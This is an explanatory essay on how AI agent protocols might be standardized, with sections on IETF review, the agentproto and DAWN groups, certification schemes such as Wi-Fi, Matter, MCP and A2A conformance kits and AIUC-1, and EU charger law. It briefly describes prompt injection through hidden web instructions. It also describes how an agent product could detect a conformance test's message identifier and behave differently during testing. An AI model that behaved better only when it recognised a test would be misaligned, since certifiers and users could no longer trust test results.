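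For the bookkeeping assistant, authors would have to explain what happens if someone records its request to pay an invoice and sends the request again. They might say that each request carries a number the server accepts only once, or that the protocol has no defense of its own and relies on the encrypted connection underneath. RFC 3552 allows either answer as long as the authors give it.

RFC 3552 also assumes that the attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end. That assumption suits agents badly, because if a model reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, the attacker directs one end of the exchange without breaking into the computer. Authors can discuss such attacks, but the standard checklist was written for other kinds.

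RFC 7258, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, appeared in May 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of government surveillance. It treats mass monitoring as an attack that IETF protocols should make harder where possible. It doesn't require a separate section on monitoring, but authors must be able to explain, if asked, whether monitoring is relevant to their protocol, how they considered it and why they made their design decisions. A directory of agents would raise the question, because a log of its queries could show that someone's agent had been looking for a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer.

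Whether these requirements have any effect depends mainly on the reviewers. A director can hold up a document whose security section is thin, and authors know this. RFC 7258 came up in a dispute over TLS 1.3, the encryption standard for web connections. In 2018, banks and other companies wanted an option that would let data center operators decrypt internal traffic, partly to find faults and fraud. Opponents warned that others could use the option for surveillance, and the working group did not adopt it. Later that year, ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant that allows such decryption.

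The IETF could therefore withhold its approval but could not stop anyone from building the feature elsewhere. It doesn't inspect products, so a company that skips a mandatory protection faces no penalty from the IETF. No IETF rule requires a specification to include a section on harm from an agent's own actions, covering things like how a user can stop the agent, though a careful group could write one.

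### The vote in Vienna

The IETF's plans for agents changed several times before the July meeting. According to Raggett's report to a W3C mailing list, a draft charter in January 2026 named A2A as the expected baseline for a new agent protocol. In March the IETF held a coordination meeting in Shenzhen to survey the work inside and outside the IETF and identify what it could take on, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026). By July the proposal was to leave MCP and A2A in place and standardize a layer beneath them.

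The organizers expected 200 people in Vienna, and the IETF's attendance list has 368. At the end the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
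| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on the draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

In a show of hands at the IETF, participants favored forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. If roughly the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 wanted a group but objected to its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, cautioned against confusing "correct" with "complete", which may explain some of the votes against the scope. The figures come from draft minutes that a co-chair compiled with an AI tool. A show of hands at the IETF isn't binding, and the chairs still had to confirm any consensus on the mailing list.

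The last row is probably the worst news for supporters. In an organization that prizes running code, 137 people were willing to work on documents, but only 42 were willing to implement them.

### The dispute over sessions

The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) slides reproduce the draft charter, which proposed two main standards. A session protocol would set up, maintain and end communication among agents and tools, including live voice and video. A framework would describe how this protocol fits with others for identity, permission and transport.

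In the presenters' example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip, and the agent passes parts of the job to other agents. The user then decides to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach whichever agent is handling the hotel, perhaps through two intermediaries, and it may need to overtake a large file already on its way. The presenters argued that HTTP can't do this because it treats each request separately, and that existing protocols for live media include nothing specific to agents. If MCP and A2A each adopt their own solution, an agent that uses both will have to translate between them. Yao and Liu (2026) had argued more broadly in June, in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, that current protocols lack the foundations for open, resilient use across the Internet.

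The timing was awkward because MCP was about to drop its own sessions in its July revision, due five days later. Maxwell Gerber asked in the meeting's chat how a new session layer would work with MCP, though he later said he might be reading too much into the word "session". The IETF's sessions, unlike MCP's, would serve to tie many participants to one job. Rosenberg said a protocol could offer sessions and still let a provider spread the work over many machines, and he saw MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed.

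Ted Hardie, a long-time IETF participant, suggested that the group drop the word and define how "context" travels with a job as it passes between companies. For the business trip, the context would include which booking belongs to which request and what has changed since. Rosenberg liked this version. Brian Trammell warned that AI researchers use "context" to mean the text available to a model, and he asked for the smallest set of functions that would make anything new possible.

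Others doubted that the work belonged in a protocol. Richard Barnes pointed out that HTTP, email and several other successful protocols have no way to pause and resume a conversation, and he suspected that applications should handle this. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has an identifier that agents share when they work toward the same objective. Trammell replied that the IETF could define exactly what such an identifier means and let A2A and other protocols use the definition. That would be a much smaller task than the one in the draft charter.

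Farrell, a co-author of RFC 7258, raised the most serious security objection. Each agent in a chain may need to pass on information about what the user has authorized, and he saw no proof of concept that anyone could handle this safely. He suggested that the IETF wait for others to produce one before deciding which gaps to fill. His suggestion amounts to the adoption view, although he is one of the people whose expertise is supposed to justify going to the IETF.

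Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on top of a new one. Eight of the nine proponents listed in Krishnan's request work for Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile or Alibaba, not for Anthropic or Google. The chairs stressed that the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them. In one encouraging sign, Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the draft charter.

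### DAWN, the group that got its charter

Another proposed group, DAWN (Discovery of Agents With Names), met two days before agentproto to discuss how a client finds out that an agent exists and how to reach it. The IETF (2026) meeting notes record many requests for a narrower scope. Rosenberg wanted to exclude Internet-wide discovery because he thought it was unsolvable. Hardie advised finding out which proprietary methods people already use successfully and standardizing those, instead of starting with a shared vocabulary for everything agents can do. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, warned twice against trying to "boil the ocean", and at the end he was unsure whether the IETF would charter anything.

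Three months later it did. The charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), won approval on October 22. DAWN will define a way for a client to request a minimum of public information about an agent or a similar resource, such as its type, its address and the protocols it supports. The charter describes where this has to work:

- on a local network, for example to find all the agents in a shop
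- inside an organization, for example to find the agents available to employees
- between cooperating parties that already trust each other, for example to let a company's customers find its agents over the Internet.

It excludes catalogs of capabilities, search and indexing across the wider Internet, managing agents' identities, and all communication after the initial discovery. It also excludes judging whether an agent is trustworthy, beyond ensuring that nobody alters the information in transit.

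Leaving out trust was controversial. M. Usama Sardar argued in July that it made little sense when some of the agents found on the Internet might be malicious. The final charter avoids much of this problem by limiting DAWN to parties that already have a relationship, but it leaves the hard part, finding unfamiliar parties, to others. Someone whose agent is looking for a plumber it has never dealt with will still need a search service, and the charter doesn't address the influence that, as Branscombe noted, comes with running one.

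### What happened to agentproto

Agentproto's status after July is less clear. DAWN's charter names it as an example of a working group to coordinate with, which suggests that the IESG expected it to become one. The agenda for a session on auditing at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, held from November 14 to 20, listed agentproto as related work. Neither document gives its status or shows that the IESG had approved a charter or that the dispute over scope was over. At the end of the July meeting, area director Charles Eckel promised a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter text.

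If agentproto were chartered quickly, started work at the end of 2026, and took as long as the QUIC group did, it would publish its main standard in mid-2031. By then MCP, at two releases a year, would have released about nine more versions. QUIC was an unusually large project, and a smaller specification could be ready much sooner, which is one practical reason to take Trammell's advice.

### Other standards bodies

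Other open bodies besides the IETF are working on agents. The W3C launched an AI Agent Protocol Community Group in May 2025 to develop ways for agents to find, identify and work with each other on the web. W3C community groups can publish specifications, but these become W3C standards only if a formal working group takes them up. In 2023, the IEEE opened a project, P3394, on an interface for agents built on language models.

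In December 2025, Ecma International, the industry body that publishes the standard behind JavaScript, approved five standards for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). Each NLIP message states what kind of content it holds, which can be ordinary language. The designers rely on AI models to interpret the content, so two companies don't have to agree on a vocabulary first. Unlike MCP, NLIP is a formal standard, but it lacks MCP's wide adoption among developers.

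Despite the large number of groups, Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the W3C and IETF than she thought people would expect. One IETF group is defining how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content. It doesn't cover how to identify visiting crawlers, which another IETF group handles.

### FIPA and the problem of private beliefs

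Open standards bodies have tried to standardize agent communication before. In the early 1990s, DARPA-funded researchers developed KQML, a language in which each message combined content with a verb such as "ask" or "tell". Teams interpreted the verbs differently, so their agents often couldn't communicate. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and universities set up in Switzerland in 1996, tried to fix this by giving each verb an exact meaning in formal logic. FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE in 2005.

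Suppose that a supplier's agent *i* informs a buyer's agent *j* of a fact φ, that a part is in stock. FIPA's definition has two parts:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that *j* believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. The supplier may therefore send the message only if it believes the part is in stock and does not believe that the buyer already has a view on this. The message is meant to make the buyer believe that the part is in stock.

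The definition is precise, but nobody outside the supplier can check whether the supplier has followed it, because an honest supplier and a lying one send the same message. Munindar Singh made this criticism in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). He argued that a conformance test is impossible when the meaning of a message depends on the sender's private mental state, and that companies competing in an open market can't assume sincerity. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. The supplier would take on a commitment by saying that the part is in stock, and the buyer could later show that the supplier had broken it.

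Judged by RFC 5218's criteria, FIPA probably failed mainly because it met no pressing need. The agents of the time couldn't do much that ordinary software couldn't, and the web offered an easier way to connect programs. FIPA's logic doesn't fully explain the failure, since programmers built working platforms on its specifications, most famously JADE, and platforms from different makers did exchange messages. The untestable definitions are still a warning, because a committee spent years perfecting a part of the standard that no customer could verify.

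Current agents would make FIPA's problem worse, since even their makers can't reliably tell what a language model "believes". The draft agentproto charter avoids this problem by ruling out standards for agents' behavior, decision-making and planning. A2A mostly avoids it too, because the other side can observe and respond to an "input required" state, and a client that receives a "completed" task can inspect the result. The problem could return with proposals that an agent declare its intent, like the one a participant sketched at the July meeting. A declared intent can be a useful record for holding the agent's owner accountable, but a protocol can't guarantee that it matches what the agent is about to do.

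### The ultra-wideband deadlock

A standards body can also fail because its members can't agree. In 2002 US regulators opened a wide band of radio frequencies to low-power devices, and the IEEE's 802.15.3a group set out to standardize a fast short-range link for uses such as sending video across a room. Members submitted 23 proposals, and by 2003 mergers and votes had reduced them to two. Intel and Texas Instruments led support for one, and Motorola's chip business, later spun off as Freescale, led support for the other.

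The two designs sent signals in incompatible ways, and each camp had invested money and patents in its own. The group's rules required 75 percent of the votes to confirm a winner. Neither side reached that threshold in more than two years of voting, and in January 2006 the members voted to disband. The Intel camp had already taken its design to Ecma, which published it in December 2005. Wireless USB products used the design, but few people bought them, while Wi-Fi kept getting faster.

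A supermajority rule is meant to stop a bare majority from imposing its design on everyone else. Here it gave each camp a veto, and companies that couldn't win in one standards body went to another. Companies developing agent protocols have at least as many venues to choose from.

### How far a narrow scope helps

Supporters of the IETF can reply that both failures are reasons to choose a small problem, as Vyncke and Hardie urged for DAWN. A group that standardizes only the messages people already need to exchange won't spend years defining beliefs, and its members will have less to fight over.

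Narrowing the charter addresses FIPA's problems well but the ultra-wideband deadlock less well. The 802.15.3a group covered only one radio layer for one kind of network. It failed because two well-funded camps had already built rival designs for that layer, and a narrower charter wouldn't have changed that.

The IETF uses rough consensus instead of a 75 percent rule, but that doesn't guarantee a decision either. Its group on WebRTC, which lets browsers make video calls, spent years debating which video format every browser must support. One camp wanted H.264, which much existing hardware used but required patent licenses, and the other wanted Google's royalty-free VP8. The group failed to reach consensus in November 2013. A year later it settled on requiring browsers to support both, which kept the calls working but meant every browser maker had to implement two formats.

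A standards body is therefore most likely to succeed where no large company has yet committed heavily to an incompatible design, or where the rivals' designs already share a base. Finding agents inside an organization and agreeing on what a shared job identifier means may be such cases. Shopping by agents is closer to the ultra-wideband case, because Google and OpenAI each have their own commerce protocol and partners who have built on it. A neutral forum would be most useful for shopping but also most likely to deadlock there.

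## The case for tying a name or key to passing tests

The IETF can publish a careful specification, but it doesn't check whether anyone follows it. Supporters of certification think many standards fail because no one checks. A manufacturer in a hurry reads the specification and builds something that works with its own products. It fixes incompatibilities with other products only when failing a test would deny it something it wants, such as the right to print a logo, a key that other products require, or a place on a retailer's shelves.

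A2A's agent cards give this view some support. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, queried 22,341 web hosts of companies that offer programming interfaces. 20,185 hosts answered, but only 65 companies served a card. Ten cards passed every check of their structure, and 41 failed a hard requirement. Fifteen were at an address that A2A had abandoned a year earlier, which current clients don't check. Lane blames the lack of feedback to publishers on whether their cards work.

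Unofficial testers can misread a specification as easily as makers can, though, and the figure of 41 is probably too high. Lane marked cards as wrong for using a field called "supportedInterfaces" or for leaving out one called "url". According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, version 1.0 replaced "url" with "supportedInterfaces", so some of the failing cards may be the most up to date.

### Who tests, and what it costs

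The IEEE writes the 802.11 standards but doesn't certify products. A separate industry association, the Wi-Fi Alliance, has done so since March 2000 and owns the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" logo. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) gives the procedure:

1. The maker, which must be a member, applies and receives an identification number for the product.
2. It chooses an independent laboratory that the Alliance has trained and authorized, and sends two samples with all their software.
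3. The lab runs the Alliance's tests. The maker's staff may watch but can't change the product once testing has begun.
4. The lab reports every result. If the product fails, the maker can modify it and try again as often as it likes, usually for another fee.
5. The Alliance's staff check the results and the maker's membership, then grant the certificate and the right to use the logo.

An older InternetNews article, *The Testing Before the Test*, reported that 25 to 30 percent of products failed on the first try. Their makers had paid for the test and wanted to pass, so most of these faults were presumably honest mistakes.

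A certificate lasts for the life of the equipment, as long as the maker remains a member in good standing. A material change to the hardware or software requires a retest, but the Alliance relies on the maker to report the change.

The USB-IF and the Bluetooth SIG, the association that owns the Bluetooth name and specifications, run similar programs:

| | Wi-Fi Alliance | USB-IF | Bluetooth SIG |
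|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Authorized labs; in some cases the maker | Independent labs or the USB-IF's own workshops | Recognized labs, mainly for the radio; the maker for many other tests |
| What they test | Security, speed, and working with other certified products | Electrical signals, power, connectors, standard commands, and working with other devices | The radio and each Bluetooth function the product claims |
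| Main costs besides lab fees | Membership, plus $750 per new product | Membership at about $5,000 a year, including use of the logo | Basic membership is free; roughly $10,000 per design, or about half for paying members |
| If the product fails | No logo until it passes | No logo until it passes | No license to sell it as a Bluetooth product |
| If it changes later | Retest after a material change | New test, unless it is similar enough to a certified product | New qualification if the Bluetooth design changes |

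The Bluetooth SIG has the most leverage, because a company's license to the members' patents and to the Bluetooth name depends on completing its process. A company that skips either of the other two programs can't use that program's logo but can still sell the product.

Cost is the usual complaint, especially from small firms. The Wi-Fi Alliance cut its fee for a new product to $750 in January 2026, from $5,000 or $7,500 depending on the route. Makers can also reuse earlier test results, so a doorbell company that builds in an unmodified certified Wi-Fi module doesn't have to test the radio again. But it still pays $6,000 a year for the cheapest ordinary membership and $4,000 per product.

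### The WPA3 requirement

Certifiers can also use their tests to push a whole industry toward better security, as the Wi-Fi Alliance did with WPA3, the successor to the WPA2 security method. An attacker can record a device joining a WPA2 network and then try millions of passwords against the recording. WPA3 makes guessing far slower because each guess requires a live exchange with the network.

WPA3 was optional when the Wi-Fi Alliance introduced it in 2018. The Alliance has required it for all new certified devices since July 1, 2020, according to its *Wi-Fi Security Roadmap and WPA3 Updates* (2020). Coleman (2022), in *Why is WPA2 Security Still Prevalent in the Enterprise?*, reported that most Wi-Fi radios then reaching the market supported WPA3. The Alliance, a private association, had changed most new products in little more than two years without a law.

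The rule had a large exemption. DEKRA, one of the test labs, told makers in its notice *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED WPA3™ Will Be Mandatory from July, 2020* that products already certified for WPA2 didn't need the new test, and that makers could go on certifying new products derived from them.

Actual use has lagged much further behind. Coleman found that most companies still ran WPA2 on equipment that supported WPA3. A conference presentation, *WPA3 Deployment Challenges* (2026), put adoption at about 10 percent, with a question mark. SecureW2's *Evil Twin Downgrade* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found WPA3 on fewer than 1 percent of access points. Nearly all of the WPA3 access points that used a shared password also accepted WPA2. SecureW2 sells network security, and the two adoption figures may not be comparable, but both are low. One reason, according to *Why Is WPA3 Adoption So Slow* (2026), is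 that makers of home equipment are reluctant to make changes that might break connections.

The newer 6 GHz band is an exception. Networks there can't use WPA2, so anyone who wants the extra capacity has to accept newer security.

The Wi-Fi Alliance tests what a product can do, but the owner decides how to set it up. The same would be true of certified agents. A test could show that a client can ask for approval before each payment, but the company using it might have turned this off. Certification also doesn't guarantee that the required method is sound. The first certified Wi-Fi products used encryption that researchers soon broke.

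### The resistor in the USB-C cable

In November 2015 Benson Leung, a Google engineer who worked on the Chromebook Pixel laptop, began testing USB-C cables he bought on Amazon and posting the results as reviews. Many of the cables had the same fault.

A cable with an old rectangular USB plug at one end and USB-C at the other must contain a resistor of 56 kilohms. It connects the 5-volt supply to a signaling pin, and the phone connects that pin to ground through its own resistor of 5.1 kilohms. If the cable's resistor has a value of R kilohms, the phone measures a voltage of

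V = 5 × 5.1 / (5.1 + R)

With the correct resistor, the voltage is about 0.42 volts, so the phone should draw only the ordinary current for an older USB port, which is 0.5 or 0.9 amps on most computers. Many of the cables had a 10-kilohm resistor instead, which gives about 1.69 volts and signals that 3 amps are available. A phone that follows the specification may then try to draw up to six times what the port can supply. A good port shuts itself off, but a poor one can overheat or fail.

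The buyer would probably have liked the faulty cable, because it might charge the phone faster. The damage, if any, would show up in another company's charger or laptop. Few people would trace it back to the cable, so market feedback works badly for this kind of flaw.

In February 2016 Leung tested a cable that had the wrong resistor and swapped power and ground wires. It disabled the USB-C ports on his laptop and ruined two pieces of test equipment, probably because of the swapped wires.

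The specification was clear about the resistor, and the USB-IF already had a certification program, but makers could skip certification. Some well-known companies sold cables that didn't follow the specification. The phone maker OnePlus offered refunds in November 2015 for cables with the wrong resistor. In March 2016 Amazon banned USB-C cables that didn't follow the specification. Removal from Amazon's store was a stronger penalty than losing a USB-IF logo that few buyers looked for.

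### A certificate that software can check

Matter is a smart-home standard published in 2022 by the Connectivity Standards Alliance (CSA), whose members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung. Each Matter device leaves the factory with its own private key and a device attestation certificate, which identifies the maker and the model. It also carries a declaration, signed by the CSA, that the model passed certification, so Matter doesn't depend on buyers noticing a logo.

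Suppose a user adds a light bulb to a phone app. The app sends the bulb a random number, and the bulb returns a signed answer that includes this number and the declaration. The app then checks:

- that the signature matches the key in the bulb's certificate, and that the answer contains the random number, so the bulb can't replay an old answer
- that the certificate traces back to an authority the CSA has approved
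- that the CSA signed the declaration, and that it names the same maker and model as the certificate.

The app can also check the Distributed Compliance Ledger, a shared database that records which software versions of each model the CSA has certified and whether it has withdrawn that certification. A maker that updates the bulb's software can add the new version to the ledger without replacing the certificate inside every bulb.

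If a check fails, the app may refuse the bulb or just warn the user, depending on the app maker's policy. The certificate shows that the key belongs to a certified model, but the app generally has to rely on the bulb to report which software it is running. An attacker who has replaced the software without losing the key could still pass. Whoever controls the approved keys can also shut out rivals, a power Apple has through its licensing of iPhone accessories.

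### What exists for agents

MCP has the beginnings of such a system, mostly for its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. The maintainers released the public conformance suite in January 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol site, and the first ratings of official SDKs were due a month later. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets out three levels. A Tier 1 SDK must pass every applicable required test, and its maintainers must fix critical bugs within seven days. Tier 2 requires passing 80 percent of those tests and allows two weeks for fixes, and Tier 3 has no minimum. An SDK's maintainers assess it and submit evidence, and a working group decides its tier. The group can demote an SDK whose latest stable release fails tests continuously for four weeks.

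For example, an audit in August 2026 left the official SDK for PHP, a programming language, in Tier 3, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. The SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, mainly because it failed 38 of the 39 scored scenarios for authorization, the rules on who may access what. Its maintainers had listed all these failures publicly. A developer could use the SDK with some confidence to write a server, but should probably choose another for a client that handles private data.

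But the thresholds let a client library reach Tier 2 while failing 10 of those 50 tests, and no rule prevents all 10 from being authorization tests. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs*, the proposal that ties new features to tests, doesn't require any security tests beyond what the specification demands.

Anyone can run the suite on their own product and report a percentage, but the working group doesn't rate libraries from outside the project, let alone servers or agents. The maker of one outside library publishes its results in a file called *Conformance evidence* and says they are not certification.

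A2A also has a self-run test kit. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes the edition for version 0.3, which reads an agent's card to decide what to test. If the card lists streaming results as a capability, the streaming tests become compulsory, and failing them counts as false advertising. The kit assigns one of four levels, from non-compliant to fully compliant. A newer kit has SDKs in different languages work through set scenarios together, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes its use on the Java SDK. The newer kit is closer to the Wi-Fi labs' testing because it checks interoperability as well as conformance. Neither kit produces a key that another agent can check.

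The first official MCP certification is for people. The Agentic AI Foundation launched it on September 14, and *Introducing the MCPA* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a two-hour, beginner-level multiple-choice exam. The certification may help employers, but it doesn't show whether anything a certified person builds is safe.

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certificate for AI agents, called AIUC-1, in 2025. It covers more than 50 controls against risks such as unauthorized actions and hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and it isn't tied to MCP or A2A. According to the auditing firm Schellman, the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited auditor gathers evidence about the practices of the company seeking certification. Supporters include the auditors that offer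 the service, among them the standards organization BSI. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani told the accounting firm Sensiba that assurance should rest on evidence of "how AI systems actually behave".

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the company seeking a certificate decides which agent to submit and picks its own auditor. Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this to credit rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents.

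Wi-Fi makers also choose and pay their labs, so that criticism doesn't apply only to AIUC-1. But the Wi-Fi labs are independent and measure results against a published pass mark, while AIUC does the technical testing itself and accredits the auditors. The insurance argument has some force, but only for harms that lead to claims, and only once there have been enough claims to be costly.

### When the certified product keeps changing

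A Wi-Fi router may get new software a few times a year, and little of it affects the radio. A company may edit its agent's prompts every week, and the model's provider may also replace the model. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists changes that should prompt a reassessment. They include changes to the model, its safety settings, and the agent's prompts, tools, permissions and memory.

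AIUC-1 combines an annual audit with technical retests every quarter. An agent that changes weekly has about 52 versions a year, so four rounds of tests would leave about 48 untested. Some changes also happen without the agent's maker doing anything. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, describes companies that add a new version of a tool and leave the old one running. An agent still connected to the old version gets slightly wrong answers without any error.

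Even an unchanged agent may handle the same request differently on different days, so one pass proves little. If an agent passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.1 percent, or 10 failures a day for an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30,000 clean trials, and testing would have to start again with each new model. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an attacker will try to make real use differ from the trials.

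Perhaps the best reply is to certify the parts that stay the same when the model changes. The client that passes a model's requests to a tool is ordinary software. Suppose a rule requires the client to get the user's approval before it calls any tool marked as deleting data. A lab can send the client thousands of deletion requests, without using an AI model, and check that none gets through unapproved. The result still applies if the company changes models, much as the doorbell maker can rely on the tests of its Wi-Fi module.

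This covers only part of the risk. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether the whole system is under control, and the same is true of assessing the client alone. A server could still mark its deletion tool as harmless, or the user could approve a request without reading it. But a certified client would remove one common cause of failure.

Another reply is to test continuously. Conformance tests run automatically and are easy to repeat, and the A2A kit includes a sample script that blocks a release if a mandatory test fails. A certifier could also issue keys that expire after a week unless the product passes again. AIUC suggests retesting only the controls that a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest are unaffected. That seems workable when the change is a new tool or a higher spending limit, but it is much harder when the change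 is a new model or a rewritten prompt, which could affect almost anything the agent does.

Frequent tests are also easier to cheat on if a product can recognize them. Developers who use the A2A kit are asked to make tasks run longer when a message identifier starts with "test-resubscribe-message-id". This has a legitimate purpose, because the test needs a task that is still running, but it also lets a product detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests in a similar way and ran cleaner during them. A serious scheme would need an outside lab to run unannounced tests that look like normal traffic, which would cost much more than running a script.

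All of these schemes also need someone to reject products that fail. For MCP servers, the obvious candidates are the companies behind the largest AI applications, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Toolmakers would have a strong reason to pass if OpenAI blocked untested servers from ChatGPT, but OpenAI would then control access to ChatGPT for tools that compete with its own.

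## The case for rules set by public authorities

A government can keep products that fail a test out of a whole market, including products from companies that would never apply for a certificate. Supporters of public rules argue that the companies that best understand a problem sometimes earn more by leaving it unsolved. They can make this argument while conceding that officials design worse protocols than engineers do.

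The first argument for public rules concerns security. Suppose a safer login adds $2 to the cost of an Internet-connected camera, saves its owner 50 cents in expected losses, and saves strangers $5. The change is worth making, but an informed buyer would pay at most 50 cents extra for it, so a maker that adds it loses sales to one that doesn't. In October 2016 attackers used thousands of hijacked devices, many of them cameras and video recorders that still had factory passwords, to cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and other sites. Most owners probably never noticed. A law that requires the safer login raises every maker's costs by the same $2, so no maker loses sales to a competitor by complying.

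Incompatibility can also be profitable, because accessories that fit only one company's phones discourage customers from switching. Smaller rivals may want a common connector, but the market leader can stay out of the standards body and has little need for a certification logo. An AI company with the most popular assistant would be in a similar position if tools built for that assistant didn't work with any other.

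### The 2009 agreement and its adapter clause

The European Union tried to persuade phone makers to adopt a common charger before it required one by law. In 2009, by the European Commission's count, phones in Europe used about 30 kinds of charger. That June, with the Commission threatening legislation, Nokia, Samsung, Apple and other makers signed an agreement to support chargers with a micro-USB plug.

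The agreement had a loophole that let a phone with a different port comply if its maker offered an adapter. Apple kept its own connector and sold an adapter separately, and in 2012 it introduced another proprietary connector, Lightning. The agreement worked well on most other makers, which had little reason to resist it. They switched to micro-USB, and the number of charger types fell to about three.

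The Commission rejected a later industry proposal that would also have let makers keep their own ports. In January 2020 the European Parliament called for a common charger, by law if necessary, according to EU Monitor. Apple objected that such a rule "stifles innovation rather than encouraging it", and warned that it would turn existing Lightning accessories into waste.

### What the directive requires

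The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2380* (2022) requires USB-C ports on many rechargeable devices. The rule has applied to new phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and eight other kinds of device since December 28, 2024, and to new laptops since April 28, 2026. Devices that charge only wirelessly are exempt.

Devices that charge at more than 15 watts must also support USB Power Delivery, the standard method for fast charging. Makers may add their own methods, but Power Delivery must still work fully whichever charger the owner uses. The directive thus guarantees a common minimum and lets makers compete to improve on it. Sellers that offer a device with a charger must also offer it without one.

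Apple executive Greg Joswiak said in October 2022 that the company would have to comply, and Apple released the iPhone 15 with USB-C worldwide in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline. Apple had already put USB-C in laptops and some iPads, so it might eventually have switched the iPhone too, but thirteen years of voluntary efforts had not led to that change.

### Waste, savings and the 2026 report

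The estimated benefits are modest. Discarded and unused chargers make up about 11,000 tonnes of electronic waste a year in the EU, EUbusiness reported, and the Commission expected its proposal to remove only about 1,000 tonnes of it. The Commission also expected consumers to save €250 million a year on chargers they didn't need, according to EUbusiness, or about 55 cents per person.

No one has yet published a thorough comparison of these forecasts with results. The European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) recommends extending the law to virtual-reality headsets, personal drones, most game controllers, and wearables such as smartwatches. Its estimates for the four groups add up to about €78 million a year in savings for consumers and about €33 million in costs for manufacturers. The environmental case is weaker because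 most wearables already come without a charger, so redesigning them would create 116 tonnes of extra waste a year, more than the other three groups would save.

Two findings in the report complicate the case for mandates. More than 60 percent of owners of the devices studied had trouble at least once using a charger other than the one supplied, partly because some products with a USB-C port don't fully follow the USB specifications. And the makers of products not yet covered mostly had practical rather than commercial reasons for using their own connectors. Toothbrush makers, for example, reported that USB-C ports kept failing safety tests because moisture can short the closely spaced pins, and the Commission left toothbrushes out.

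The directive also regulated only devices, so chargers needed a second law. From December 14, 2028, chargers for these devices must have at least one USB-C port and a detachable cable. IPJoin's *Commission advances in the completion of the Common Charger initiative*, a repost of a Commission notice, says the first law made roughly half of the EU market for power supplies interoperable and that the second should add 35 to 40 percent. A rule for agents could leave a similar gap if it covered the AI application but not the tools.

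### When the connector changes

The directive names a 2021 edition of the USB-C standard. The Commission can replace that edition without a new directive by amending the technical annex through a delegated act. It must first consult national experts. The act then takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. The Commission used this power in 2023 to move to newer editions, and its guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) refers to the annex as amended.

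That works for a new edition of USB-C, but replacing USB-C with a different connector would be much harder. The Commission has to consider how far the market has accepted a specification, yet no one can sell a phone in the EU whose only charging port is a new design. A maker could add the new port beside a USB-C one, or try it on products outside the law or in other countries, but each of these gives weaker evidence of acceptance than a normal launch. USB-C appeared in 2014, five years after the agreement on micro-USB, and soon made micro-USB look outdated. If the EU had written micro-USB into law in 2009, USB-C would have needed official permission to replace it.

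### GOSIP

The US government had earlier required a technology that the market never adopted. The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listed the OSI protocols that federal agencies had to ask for when they bought networking products. The requirement took effect on August 15, 1990.

Officials knew they were ahead of the market. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) lists stimulating the development of commercial OSI products among its aims, and says such products "are or soon will be available from major vendors". A version of the text on GlobalSpec, a site that sells standards, told agencies it was essential to invest in OSI at once so they would be ready for its services "as they become available".

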